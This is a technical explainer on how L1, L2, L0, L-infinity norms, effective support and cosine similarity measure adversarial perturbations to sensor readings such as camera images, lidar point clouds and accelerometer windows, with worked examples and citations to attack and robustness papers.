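# Measuring Adversarial Changes to Sensor Readings with L2, L1 and Cosine Similarity

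## Sensor readings, adversarial perturbations and the measures defined

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to a sensor's readings so that the system using them makes a mistake. The system might be a classifier that detects stop signs in camera images, or one that uses a wristband's motion data to tell whether the wearer is walking. Attackers usually keep the change small because a large one is easy to spot. The change can be measured by Euclidean distance (L2), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), or cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the original and altered readings as vectors, regardless of their magnitudes. Which of two attacks makes the smaller change can depend on the measure used.

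*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial changes in a way that covers cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasound and GPS. The definition uses a decision system f, a signal x and a distortion measure D, which it leaves unspecified. If an attacker changes x into x′, the change is adversarial when f(x′) differs from f(x), D(x′, x) is below a limit ε, and x′ is still a legitimate signal of its kind (for instance, no pixel is brighter than the camera's maximum).

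Modas and colleagues also distinguish physical perturbations, which alter the environment (a sticker on a sign, a laser aimed at a lidar), from on-signal perturbations, which alter the data after capture. An experimenter can measure an on-signal perturbation by subtracting the clean reading from the altered one. No clean reading of the same instant exists for a physical attack, so the experimenter has to compare the altered reading with a separate recording or a simulation, and the measured difference then includes ordinary noise.

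### From a sensor to a vector

All of these measures require the readings to be written as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Camera images are easy to write this way. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a list of hw intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a list of 3hw.

Motion sensors produce a series of readings over time. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes and a gyroscope measures rotation about three, and software divides the series into windows. *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) uses windows of 128 time steps, so each reading vector holds 128 × 6 = 768 numbers. Readings from a set of meters can be arranged the same way, with one channel per meter. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for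 Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. The network uses readings from two radiation monitors, taken while a crystal rotates in the beam, to classify whether the crystal is aligned. The software pads every window with zeros to 630 time steps, so each reading vector holds 630 × 2 = 1,260 numbers.

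Lidar readings are awkward to compare as vectors. The device fires laser pulses and records a point in space for each return, so N points give 3N coordinates, but the order of the points carries no meaning. Swapping two points that lie 10 metres apart leaves the scene unchanged, yet the L2 distance between the old and new vectors is about 14 metres. The number of points can also change. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing lidar perception, includes attacks that shift, delete or insert points. Only shifting preserves the vector's length, so after a deletion the old and new vectors can't be subtracted coordinate by coordinate.

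One remedy is the Chamfer distance, which matches each point with the nearest point in the other cloud and averages the distances, so the order of the points doesn't matter. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) combines it with an ordinary limit on the largest change for this reason. Another remedy is to project the scan onto a range image, a grid that stores one distance per direction, which restores a fixed length and order. However, according to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), perturbations computed on the 3D points often lose their effect after projection, because the grid rounds and distorts them.

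### The five measures

The clean reading vector is x, the altered one is x′, and the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. If four thermometers read 2, 4, 5 and 6 degrees Celsius and an attacker makes them read 3, 2, 5 and 8, then δ = (1, −2, 0, 2).

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | √9 = 3 |
| L1 norm | abs(δ₁) + … + abs(δₙ) | 5 |
| L0 count | number of coordinates where δᵢ ≠ 0 | 3 |
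| L-infinity norm | largest abs(δᵢ) | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | (x · x′) / (‖x‖₂ ‖x′‖₂) | 87 / (9 × 10.1) ≈ 0.957 |

The L0 count is not a true norm, although it is customarily called one, because doubling δ doesn't double the count. The count also depends on the unit chosen. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once. For an accelerometer, the unit could be a single value, a time step or a whole sensor.

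Unlike the other measures, cosine similarity is computed from x as well as δ. It equals 1 when x and x′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A value of 0.957 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. If an attacker multiplies every reading by the same positive number, the similarity is still exactly 1. It is undefined if all the readings are zero.

Very different changes can have equal norms, so the effective support, defined as the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, is also useful. Here it is 25/9, or about 2.8, which is roughly the number of coordinates that account for most of the change.

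### Where the norms came from

The earliest measure was L2. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for L-infinity because sensors have limited precision. An 8-bit camera discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that.

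Carlini and Wagner then built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. They chose these because earlier work had used them, and because supporters of a defence they wanted to break had claimed it was secure under two of them. They declined to rank the three and wrote that none matches human perception perfectly. They did not include L1, though *Security Matters*, a survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2018), defines it alongside the others as the Manhattan distance. The field's standard set therefore came largely from habit and from rough approximations of what people notice in pictures, which are weak reasons to use the same set for accelerometer readings.

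### Limiting an attack and describing a change

A measure has two uses, which papers do not always distinguish. One is to limit an attack while a program computes it. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) gives the usual form, which is to find the perturbation δ that maximizes the model's error, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may try. For example, an L-infinity limit lets every coordinate change a little, while an L1 limit favours sparse changes.

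The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues finds whether increasing or decreasing each coordinate would raise the model's error, then moves every coordinate by ε in that direction. For a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, this shifts the output by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation is still ε however large n becomes, so in a long vector many negligible changes add up to a large effect.

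The measures can also describe a change that already exists. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) uses L1, L2 and L-infinity as distances between a finished adversarial example and the original. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software package for testing models against attacks, use the distance to describe the model's robustness, defined as the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. Attack programs rarely find the true smallest perturbation, so in practice this figure tends to overstate robustness. A detector never receives the original reading x, so it has to compare the altered reading x′ with a model's estimate of what the sensors should read and apply the measure to the difference, called the residual.

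Confusing a measure's use as a limit on the attack with its use as a description of the result leads to uninformative findings. A fast gradient sign attack changes each of n coordinates by ε, so the perturbation has an L1 norm of nε and an L2 norm of ε√n (unless some gradients are exactly zero). A large L1 norm therefore reflects the attacker's budget, not a weakness of the system. Some attacks deliberately use two measures. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack on models of tabular data, caps the largest change and then reduces the number of features changed, because with only one of these limits the attack could change every feature or make huge changes to a few.

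Su and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and Li that also uses cosine similarity as a limit. The attack compares a clean window with three candidates: the window shifted up by ε, shifted down by ε, or altered by the proposed perturbation. It keeps the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the clean window. As Su and colleagues write the rule, it does not cap the size of a proposed perturbation that has the highest similarity.

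### Units and standardisation

If an attacker changes one accelerometer value by 1 metre per second squared and one gyroscope value by 10 degrees per second, the L2 norm of the change is √101, about 10.05, and nearly all of it comes from the gyroscope. If the gyroscope value is in radians per second instead, the same change has an L2 norm of about 1.02, and nearly all of it comes from the accelerometer. Neither norm is meaningful, because acceleration and angular velocity have different units and can't be added. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) criticises L1, L2 and L-infinity for this reason on tabular data with mixed scales, and prefers L0, which does not depend on units.

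Cosine similarity has the same problem with mixed channels, and it also depends on where the scale places zero. Converting the four thermometers above to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading. This leaves all the norms of δ unchanged but raises the cosine similarity from 0.957 to 0.99999.

The usual solution is to divide each channel by its own scale before measuring the perturbation. Rauber and colleagues divide by the allowed range of values (0 to 255 for a pixel), and Ben-Tov and colleagues by the range of each feature. *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* divides each sensor's window by its root mean square. These choices give different numbers for the same attack, so a budget cannot be interpreted without its scale. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1 on small colour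 photographs that they had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the two values are not directly comparable.

Computing the scale separately for each window causes a subtler problem, because the attack changes the scale too. The CERN software subtracts each channel's mean over the window and divides by its standard deviation. Adding 5 units to every reading in a channel therefore gives a raw L1 norm of 5 times the window length but leaves the standardised readings unchanged. Conversely, a standardised channel always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so if an attack program changes a single standardised reading, no raw recording could have produced the result.

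Fink and colleagues measured how a robustness estimate changes when an attack is limited in standardised numbers instead of the raw signal. In the raw signal, they limited the attack on each monitor to a total of 0.12 of that monitor's standard deviation, most of it a disturbance common to both monitors. The classifier withstood this attack on 79.4% of test windows. A naive attack with a single limit of 0.12 on the standardised, padded numbers gave an estimate about 70 percentage points lower. Standardisation does not explain the whole gap, because the naive attack also ignored the shared structure of the noise and altered the padding. When they kept the noise structure and either froze the mean and standard deviation or let the attack change the padding, the attack software's estimate was still 9 to 23 points below the one they got by checking each attack on the real system. When the aim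 is only to describe a change, a fixed scale for each channel, taken beforehand from clean data, avoids the moving-scale problem.

### Sums, means and window length

If each of n coordinates changes by the same amount a, the L1 norm is na and the L2 norm is a√n. With a = 0.01 on standardised readings:

| Reading vector | n | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four meters, one instant | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
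| Six motion channels, 128 steps | 768 | 7.68 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Six motion channels, 256 steps | 1,536 | 15.36 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,505 | 3.88 | 0.01 |

When each reading changes by the same amount, doubling the window length doubles L1 and multiplies L2 by about 1.4. An L2 budget from an image paper is therefore of almost no use to an engineer working with a 768-number window.

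Averaging removes this growth if the divisor is correct. The mean absolute change is L1 divided by n, and the root mean square is L2 divided by √n. Both equal 0.01 in every row of the table. Li and colleagues suggest dividing L2 by n, and warn that the result may understate the distortion when n is large. It does, because dividing by n instead of √n makes the result shrink as the vector grows.

Authors also use the same name for sums and means. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm but reported the root mean square over 784 pixels, so their figure of 0.062 for a simple linear classifier corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.74. Foolbox, which uses the mean squared distance, would give 0.0038 for a perturbation of that size. Carlini and Wagner call L2 a root-mean-square distance, but their formula sums the squared differences without averaging them.

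Taking a mean also has a drawback, since it dilutes a short disturbance. A spike of size 1 in one coordinate has L1 and L2 norms of 1 in any window, but its mean absolute change halves when the window doubles in length. Padding has the same effect. If half of a vector is filler zeros that the attacker cannot change, the mean absolute change over the whole vector is half that over the real readings.

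Su and colleagues identified a final problem, with overlapping windows in forecasting systems. These systems move the window one step at a time, so a single reading appears in many windows. Attack programs that treat each window separately change that reading differently in each one. Every window can stay within its budget even though no single altered recording could contain all the changes. Su and colleagues require the change at each time step to be the same in every window, which also gives the perturbation a definite size over the whole recording.

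## What each measure records and what it misses

Even with a fixed window and a fixed scale for each channel, L1 and L2 can give one perturbation very different sizes. The gap between them has limits, though. For any perturbation δ with n coordinates,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

The left half follows from squaring the L1 norm, which gives the sum of every δᵢ² plus a product 2 · abs(δᵢ) · abs(δⱼ) for every pair of coordinates. None of these products is negative, so the squared L1 norm is at least as large as the squared L2 norm. They are equal only when all the products are zero, which means that at most one coordinate changed.

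To prove the right half, we can write the L1 norm as the dot product of δ with the list of its signs (+1, −1, or 0 where nothing changed). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' L2 norms. If k of the n coordinates changed, the list of signs has an L2 norm of √k, so L1 is at most √k times L2, and therefore at most √n times L2. L1 reaches √n times L2 only when every coordinate changes by the same amount, up or down.

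Two attacks with the same L2 norm can differ in L1 norm by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of values in the input. This maximum is 2 for readings from four meters, about 28 for a 768-number window of motion data and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

### One hundred channels

In a system that reads 100 channels on a common scale, an attacker can change one channel by 1 or every channel by 0.1, and the L2 norm of the change is 1 either way.

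| Perturbation | L2 | L1 | L-infinity | L0 count | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.316 in ten channels | 1 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 in every channel | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in one channel, 0.01 in the other 99 | 1.005 | 1.99 | 1 | 100 | 3.9 |

By definition, L1 equals L2 multiplied by the square root of the effective support. L1 therefore depends on both the size of a change and its spread, and can order two attacks differently from L2. If one attacker changes a single channel by 1 and another changes all 100 channels by 0.05, the single-channel change is larger in L2 (1 against 0.5) but smaller in L1 (1 against 5). The order flips whenever the more concentrated change is larger in L2 by a factor smaller than the square root of the ratio of the effective supports. Here that square root is 10, so the single-channel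 change would need more than ten times the L2 norm of the other to be larger in L1 as well.

Neither order is correct in general. If every channel has independent Gaussian noise of the same strength, the probability density of a deviation depends only on its L2 norm, so L2 is the natural measure of whether a change could pass for such noise. If the noise instead has a Laplace distribution, which produces large deviations more often, the same is true of L1.

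### Effective support and the Hoyer measure

Effective support comes from signal processing, where engineers reconstruct a signal from few measurements and need to know how many of its coordinates are non-zero. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, calls it numerical sparsity and proposes it because the L0 count is unstable. Hardly any coordinate in real data is exactly zero, so the L0 count is essentially n. The effective support always lies between 1 and n, and it stays the same when all of δ is scaled by a common factor. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument above shows that it never exceeds the L0 count and equals it only when all the changed coordinates changed by the same amount.

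The effective support can be far lower than the L0 count, the number of channels changed. Lopes notes that this is unavoidable, because the only continuous function that never falls below the L0 count is the trivial one, which always equals n, the total number of channels. An attacker may therefore have changed many more than four channels even when the effective support is 4.

The effective support also equals n / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the magnitudes abs(δᵢ) divided by their mean. The effective support is n when all the magnitudes are equal (v = 0) and n/2 when their standard deviation equals their mean (v = 1).

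The last row of the table shows how small changes affect the effective support. Lopes writes that a vector with k large coordinates and many small ones has an effective support of about k, but this depends on how much the small ones add up to. Adding ninety-nine changes of 0.01 to a single change of 1 raises the effective support from 1 to 3.9. In a window of 768 numbers, adding 767 changes of 0.01 raises it to about 70, even though one coordinate accounts for 93% of the squared L2 norm.

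How strongly to discount small changes is a matter of choice. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places effective support in a family of counts that differ in this respect. Each magnitude is divided by the L1 norm to give shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the count is (p₁^α + … + pₙ^α)^(1/(1−α)). As α approaches 0, this becomes the L0 count. As α approaches 1, it becomes 2 raised to the Shannon entropy of the shares in bits. When α is 2 it is the effective support, and as α grows without limit it becomes the L1 norm divided by the L-infinity norm. The count never rises as α increases. For the last row of the table, the four values are 100, 19.7, 3.9 and 1.99, so the number of channels counted as changed depends heavily on α. Effective support has the practical advantage that anyone can compute it from the published L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation.

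A related measure puts sparsity on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined it as

(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

L1/L2 is the square root of the effective support s, so the Hoyer measure is (√n − √s) / (√n − 1). It equals 1 when a single coordinate changed and 0 when all changed by the same amount. The four rows of the table score 1, 0.76, 0 and 0.89. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* warns that several negligible non-zero values can lower the measure considerably. The 768-number window is an example of this and scores only 0.72.

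The Hoyer measure depends on n, even for the same change. Equal changes to four channels score 0.89 when there are 100 channels and 0.99 when there are 10,000, while the effective support is 4 in both cases. The Hoyer measure therefore measures how concentrated an attack is relative to the number of channels available, while effective support estimates how many channels the attack changed.

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, most of them borrowed from economists' work on inequality. One criterion is that sparsity should fall when some of a large coordinate's magnitude is moved to a smaller one, and another is that it should stay the same when a vector is joined to a copy of itself. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, met all six. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in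 Supervised Learning* (2016) reports that the Hoyer measure meets all of them except the one about copies, which it describes as inessential.

The exception can matter for sensors because doubling the sampling rate of a slow signal nearly duplicates every reading. If four of 100 coordinates change equally, this duplication lowers the Hoyer score from 0.89 to 0.86 and doubles the effective support from 4 to 8. The effective support remains 4% of n, so this percentage is safer for comparing devices with different sampling rates.

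Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, apply both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure to perturbations of images. They reject the L0 count as too strict because people can't see tiny changes. This argument is reasonable for pictures, but it applies to a wristband only if the classifier is also insensitive to tiny changes. Many classifiers are sensitive to them, which is why the fast gradient sign method works.

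### Order, sign and position

Hurley and Rickard consider it basic that a sparsity measure should not change when the coordinates are rearranged. Rearranging them does not change L1, L2, L-infinity or the L0 count either. These measures therefore give the same values for an attack that disturbs 50 consecutive accelerometer readings as for one that scatters 50 equal disturbances over the window, although the first might look like a knock and the second like static.

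The norms also don't depend on the signs of the changes. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 metres per second squared to each of 128 readings, taken 50 times a second. The L1 norm is 12.8 and the L2 norm is 1.13. Software that adds up acceleration to estimate speed will be wrong by about 0.26 metres per second at the end of the window. If the attacker alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 instead, both norms stay the same, but the errors in speed almost cancel.

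Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, make a related complaint about L1 and L2 budgets for images. These budgets limit the total change but not its distribution, so an attack can stay within one and still ruin the picture. Their example is an altered image that they judge unrecognisable, although its L2 change is only 356. They compare this with a limit of 765 for an attack on one pixel. That figure is actually the pixel's L1 limit (three colours times 255). Its L2 limit is about 442, which is still above 356. They recommend testing with L0 and L-infinity budgets instead, which they describe as constraining the spatial distribution of the change. That description is too strong, because an L0 budget caps the number of altered pixels and an L-infinity budget caps the largest alteration, but neither determines where in the picture the alterations go.

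Attacks computed under an L1 budget tend to be sparse, but the budget does not require it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single coordinate, then reran the attack on the same image without the cap, using the L1 norm of the capped perturbation as the budget. The two perturbations had about the same L1 norm, but the capped one could have a lower peak and a larger effective support. They report the peak, the effective support and the share of the change in the largest 1% and 5% of coordinates separately, because these need not change together. The L1 norm alone does not determine any of them.

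### Along and across the reading

The simplest way to see how cosine similarity depends on the clean reading is to split the perturbation into two parts. Let r be the L2 norm of the clean reading x. The part of δ along the reading has the signed length a = (δ · x) / r, which is positive if the change lengthens the reading and negative if it shortens it. The remainder is perpendicular to x and has length b. By Pythagoras,

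‖δ‖₂² = a² + b²

The altered reading extends r + a in the original direction and b across it. If θ is the angle between the clean and altered readings, then

cos θ = (r + a) / √((r + a)² + b²)

and, as long as r + a is positive, tan θ = b / (r + a). L2 gives equal weight to the two parts. In the angle, the part across the reading is what turns it, and the part along it only makes the turn somewhat larger or smaller. If b is 0 and r + a is positive, the cosine is exactly 1 however large the change.

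An L2 budget limits the angle. All the altered readings that a budget of ε allows lie in a ball of radius ε around x. If ε is smaller than r, the largest angle comes from the line that starts at the origin and just touches the ball. That line, the radius to the point of contact and the vector x form a right-angled triangle, in which x is the longest side and the radius lies opposite the angle, so

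sin θ(max) = ε / r

To reach this angle, an attacker has to pull the reading slightly towards zero while pushing it sideways. Once ε exceeds r, the ball contains the origin, so the attacker can point the reading in any direction.

An L1 budget of ε can't permit a larger angle than an L2 budget of ε, because the L2 norm never exceeds the L1 norm. An L-infinity budget of ε permits an L2 norm of up to ε√n. If the readings have a root mean square of m, their L2 norm r is m√n, so the sine of the angle is at most ε/m, regardless of window length. For example, when m is 1, a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 turns the reading vector by at most 5.7 degrees.

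A detector that accepts any reading whose cosine similarity to a reference is at least 0.99 allows an angle of up to 8.1 degrees between them. The sine of that angle is 0.141, so every change with an L2 norm below 14% of the reference's norm passes. Much larger changes also pass if they lie mostly along the reference.

For small angles, 1 − cos θ is approximately θ²/2 with θ in radians, or b²/(2r²), where b is the length of the sideways change and r is the length of the reading. Because b/r is squared, the cosine can stay close to 1 even when the change is not small. A sideways change of 10% of the reading's length gives a cosine of 0.995, and one of 1% gives 0.99995.

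L2 and cosine similarity agree completely when both vectors have length 1. In that case, as Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows by expanding the squares,

‖x − x′‖₂² = 2 − 2 cos θ

After normalisation, Euclidean distance is a function of cosine similarity, so the two measures rank all changes in the same order. Schubert uses this relationship to dismiss the common claim that cosine similarity works better than Euclidean distance for vectors with many coordinates as a myth.

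Without normalisation there is an extra term. If r′ is the L2 norm of the altered reading,

‖x − x′‖₂² = (r′ − r)² + 2rr′(1 − cos θ)

so the squared L2 norm is the sum of a change in length and a change in direction. For the four thermometers, which went from (2, 4, 5, 6) to (3, 2, 5, 8), the squared L2 norm of 9 consists of about 1.2 for length and 7.8 for direction. There is no similar formula for L1.

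### An accelerometer at rest

An accelerometer lying flat and still reads x = (0, 0, 9.8) metres per second squared, which is gravity on its vertical axis. Each of the three changes below has an L2 norm of 0.98, a tenth of the reading's L2 norm.

| Change | Altered reading | L1 | Angle | Length of altered reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along gravity | (0, 0, 10.78) | 0.98 | 0° | 10.78 |
| Sideways on one axis | (0.98, 0, 9.8) | 0.98 | 5.7° | 9.85 |
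| Equal on all three axes | (0.57, 0.57, 10.37) | 1.70 | 4.4° | 10.40 |

All three changes are the same size in L2. In L1, the equal change is the largest and the other two tie. By angle, the sideways change is the largest and the change along gravity is zero. The sideways change's angle of 5.71 degrees in the table is just below 5.74 degrees, the maximum for an L2 budget of 0.98.

A resting accelerometer should give a reading of length 9.8 whichever way it is tilted, so a detector could check the length. The change along gravity makes the reading 10% too long and would be easy to catch. The sideways change makes it only 0.5% too long, which ordinary noise could hide, but software that calculates the device's tilt from gravity would be wrong by 5.7 degrees. A check on direction would catch the sideways change but miss the one along gravity, so a detector needs both checks.

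The angle also depends on the sign of each part of the change. If the vertical part of the equal change points down instead of up, the angle rises from 4.4 to 5.0 degrees, but every norm stays the same.

For the three axes of a single sensor, L1 and effective support depend partly on how the chip is mounted. If the manufacturer had turned the chip 45 degrees about the vertical axis in its housing, the same sideways disturbance would appear as 0.69 on each of two axes. The L2 norm and the angle would be unchanged, but L1 would rise from 0.98 to 1.39 and the effective support from 1 to 2. This problem doesn't arise with 100 separate meters, because each coordinate is a real device and it makes sense to count how many an attacker disturbed.

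### Limits of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores rescaling. Schubert explains that this suits comparing texts, because repeating a document several times adds almost no information. But if an attacker doubles every reading from a set of power meters, the cosine similarity between the original and altered readings is 1, even though every altered reading is wrong by 100%.

Cosine similarity has the opposite problem when readings are near zero, where it exaggerates small changes. A gyroscope rotating at 1 radian per second about one axis reads (1, 0, 0), and a disturbance of 0.01 on another axis changes the vector's direction by 0.6 degrees. If the gyroscope is almost still and reads (0.01, 0, 0), the same disturbance changes the direction by 45 degrees and the cosine drops to 0.71. Noise alone can do this, so two successive readings from a stationary gyroscope may have almost any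 cosine even without an attack.

Subtracting each vector's mean first makes cosine similarity independent of where the scale places zero. As van Dongen and Enright (2012) note in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, the result is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For the four thermometers, it is 0.775 whether the readings are in Celsius or kelvin.

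Subtracting the mean hides any constant added to every reading. If an attacker raises all four thermometers by 20 degrees, the correlation stays at 1. With several channels, an engineer is more likely to subtract each channel's own mean over the window. For an accelerometer at rest, this removes gravity and leaves only noise, so the problem with readings near zero returns.

Many programs report 1 − cos θ as a "cosine distance", but it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.293, so the route through the middle vector totals 0.586, while the direct distance is 1. Van Dongen and Enright prove that any function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards, as 1 − cos θ does for small angles, fails in the same way.

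Slow attacks can exploit the fact that cosine distance does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker rotates a window of readings by 90 degrees in one-degree steps, and a detector adds up the cosine distances between successive windows. The total is 0.014, although the cosine distance between the first and last windows is 1. Adding up the angles gives the correct 90 degrees. The angle (called the spectral angle in work on spectra) obeys the triangle inequality, and so does √(2 − 2 cos θ), the L2 distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1.

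Schubert also shows that if the cosine similarity is c₁ between x and z and c₂ between z and y, then it is at least c₁c₂ − √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²)) between x and y. If c₁ and c₂ are both 0.99, the cosine similarity between x and y is therefore only guaranteed to be at least 0.96.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Schubert warns that computing 2 − 2 cos θ loses precision when the vectors are close together, as they usually are after an adversarial change, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a sideways change smaller than about 0.03% of the reading's length is lost or badly distorted. An experimenter who has the perturbation itself can avoid the subtraction by computing a and b from it and finding θ from tan θ = b / (r + a).

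### Different uses of cosine in attack research

The cosines above all compare a clean reading with an altered one. Papers on adversarial attacks also report cosines between two perturbations, or between two gradients, and these have different meanings. (A gradient here is the list of rates at which the model's error changes as each coordinate of the reading increases.)

*Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports cosine similarities for both gradients and perturbations. Its image classifier is a spiking network, whose units pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values. The network randomly sets how quickly each unit's stored signal fades, so an attacker computes a perturbation for one set of fade rates but uses it against another. Wang and colleagues put each test image through the network twice. The cosines between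 the two gradients clustered around 0.3, and those between the two perturbations fell mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

The cosine between two perturbations measures how closely their directions match, not how much either attack changed the image. It would be the same if both perturbations were a hundred times larger. If both perturbations move every coordinate up or down by the full budget, a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 means that they have the same sign in 70% to 75% of the coordinates.

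The cosine between two models' gradients helps predict whether an attack on one also works on the other. For a small perturbation δ, a model's error rises by approximately g · δ, where g is its gradient. If an attacker moves a distance ε along the gradient of one model, the error of a second model with gradient g₂ rises by about ε‖g₂‖₂ times the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.3, the attack raises the second model's error by about 30% as much as a step of the same length along that model's own gradient would.

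Wang and colleagues call an average gradient cosine of 0.3 low, which is fair compared with identical gradients, but it is much higher than unrelated gradients would give. Their images contain 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds how well attacks transfer between models, but the bound uses the highest gradient cosine over all inputs and holds only for small perturbations, so an average of 0.3 does not determine how well attacks transfer. The perturbations that did defeat the network transferred well from one random draw to another.

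As randomness increased across four levels, the average gradient cosine fell from 0.42 to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.26. Accuracy under a strong attack went from 27.7% to 38.7%, 38.7% and 40.5%, so most of the gain came with the first increase, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 90.6% to 84.6%. In this network, a lower gradient cosine went with better resistance, but not in proportion. At every level, the attacker could change each coordinate by at most 8/255 (an L-infinity limit).

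## Why L1 goes with sparse changes

Attacks computed under an L1 budget tend to change few coordinates, and methods that minimize the L1 norm tend to trace strange readings to few sensors. Both happen because the L1 norm doesn't penalize concentrating a change in one coordinate, as the L2 norm does. Raising the change to one coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the L1 norm, and so does raising it from 9 to 10. In the squared L2 norm, the first step adds 1 and the second adds 19.

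### The best attack under each budget

An attacker who knows the model's gradient g can estimate the rise in error from a small perturbation δ as g · δ. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), this estimate is off by an amount of order ε², so halving the budget ε makes the discrepancy roughly four times smaller. The attacker then tries to make g · δ as large as possible within the budget.

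Under an L1 budget, the solution follows from two inequalities:

g · δ ≤ abs(g₁) · abs(δ₁) + … + abs(gₙ) · abs(δₙ) ≤ (largest abs(gᵢ)) · ‖δ‖₁

Ignoring the signs and then replacing every gradient entry with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. Neither step changes the sum if the attacker puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient entry and moves it in the direction that raises the error. The gain is then ε times the L-infinity norm of g.

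Under an L-infinity budget, the L1 norm applies to the gradient g instead of the perturbation, so the gain is at most ε times the L1 norm of g. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which is the fast gradient sign method. Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain to ε times the L2 norm of g, and the best perturbation points along the gradient.

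In each case, the largest gain is the budget times a norm of the gradient g, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) also derives. The norm applied to g is the dual of the norm applied to δ. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

For example, take the gradient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and a budget of 1.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Gain | L1 norm | Effective support |
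|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | (0.88, 0.44, 0.15, 0) | 0.68 | 1.47 | 2.2 |
| L-infinity | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |

Under L-infinity, the fourth coordinate could take any value from −1 to 1, because the error does not depend on it.

A budget of 1 allows a total change of 3 under L-infinity but only 1 under L1, so the gains do not show that L-infinity attacks are stronger. If we scale all three perturbations to an L1 norm of 1, the gains are 0.6 for L1, 0.46 for L2 and 0.33 for L-infinity. For a fixed total change, the attacker does best by concentrating it.

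The same calculation indicates which attacks a model can withstand. Suppose a classifier reads a window of 768 numbers and every gradient entry is 0.01. For each unit of budget, an attacker gains 0.01 under L1, 0.28 under L2 and 7.68 under L-infinity. If instead one entry is 1 and the others are zero, the gain is 1 under all three. To resist L1 attacks, a model must not depend strongly on any single reading.

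The best L1 perturbation does not have to be sparse. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that if several gradient entries tie for the largest, the attacker can split the budget among those coordinates in any proportion for the same gain. Near-ties may well be common in sensor data, because neighbouring readings of a slowly changing signal are almost identical.

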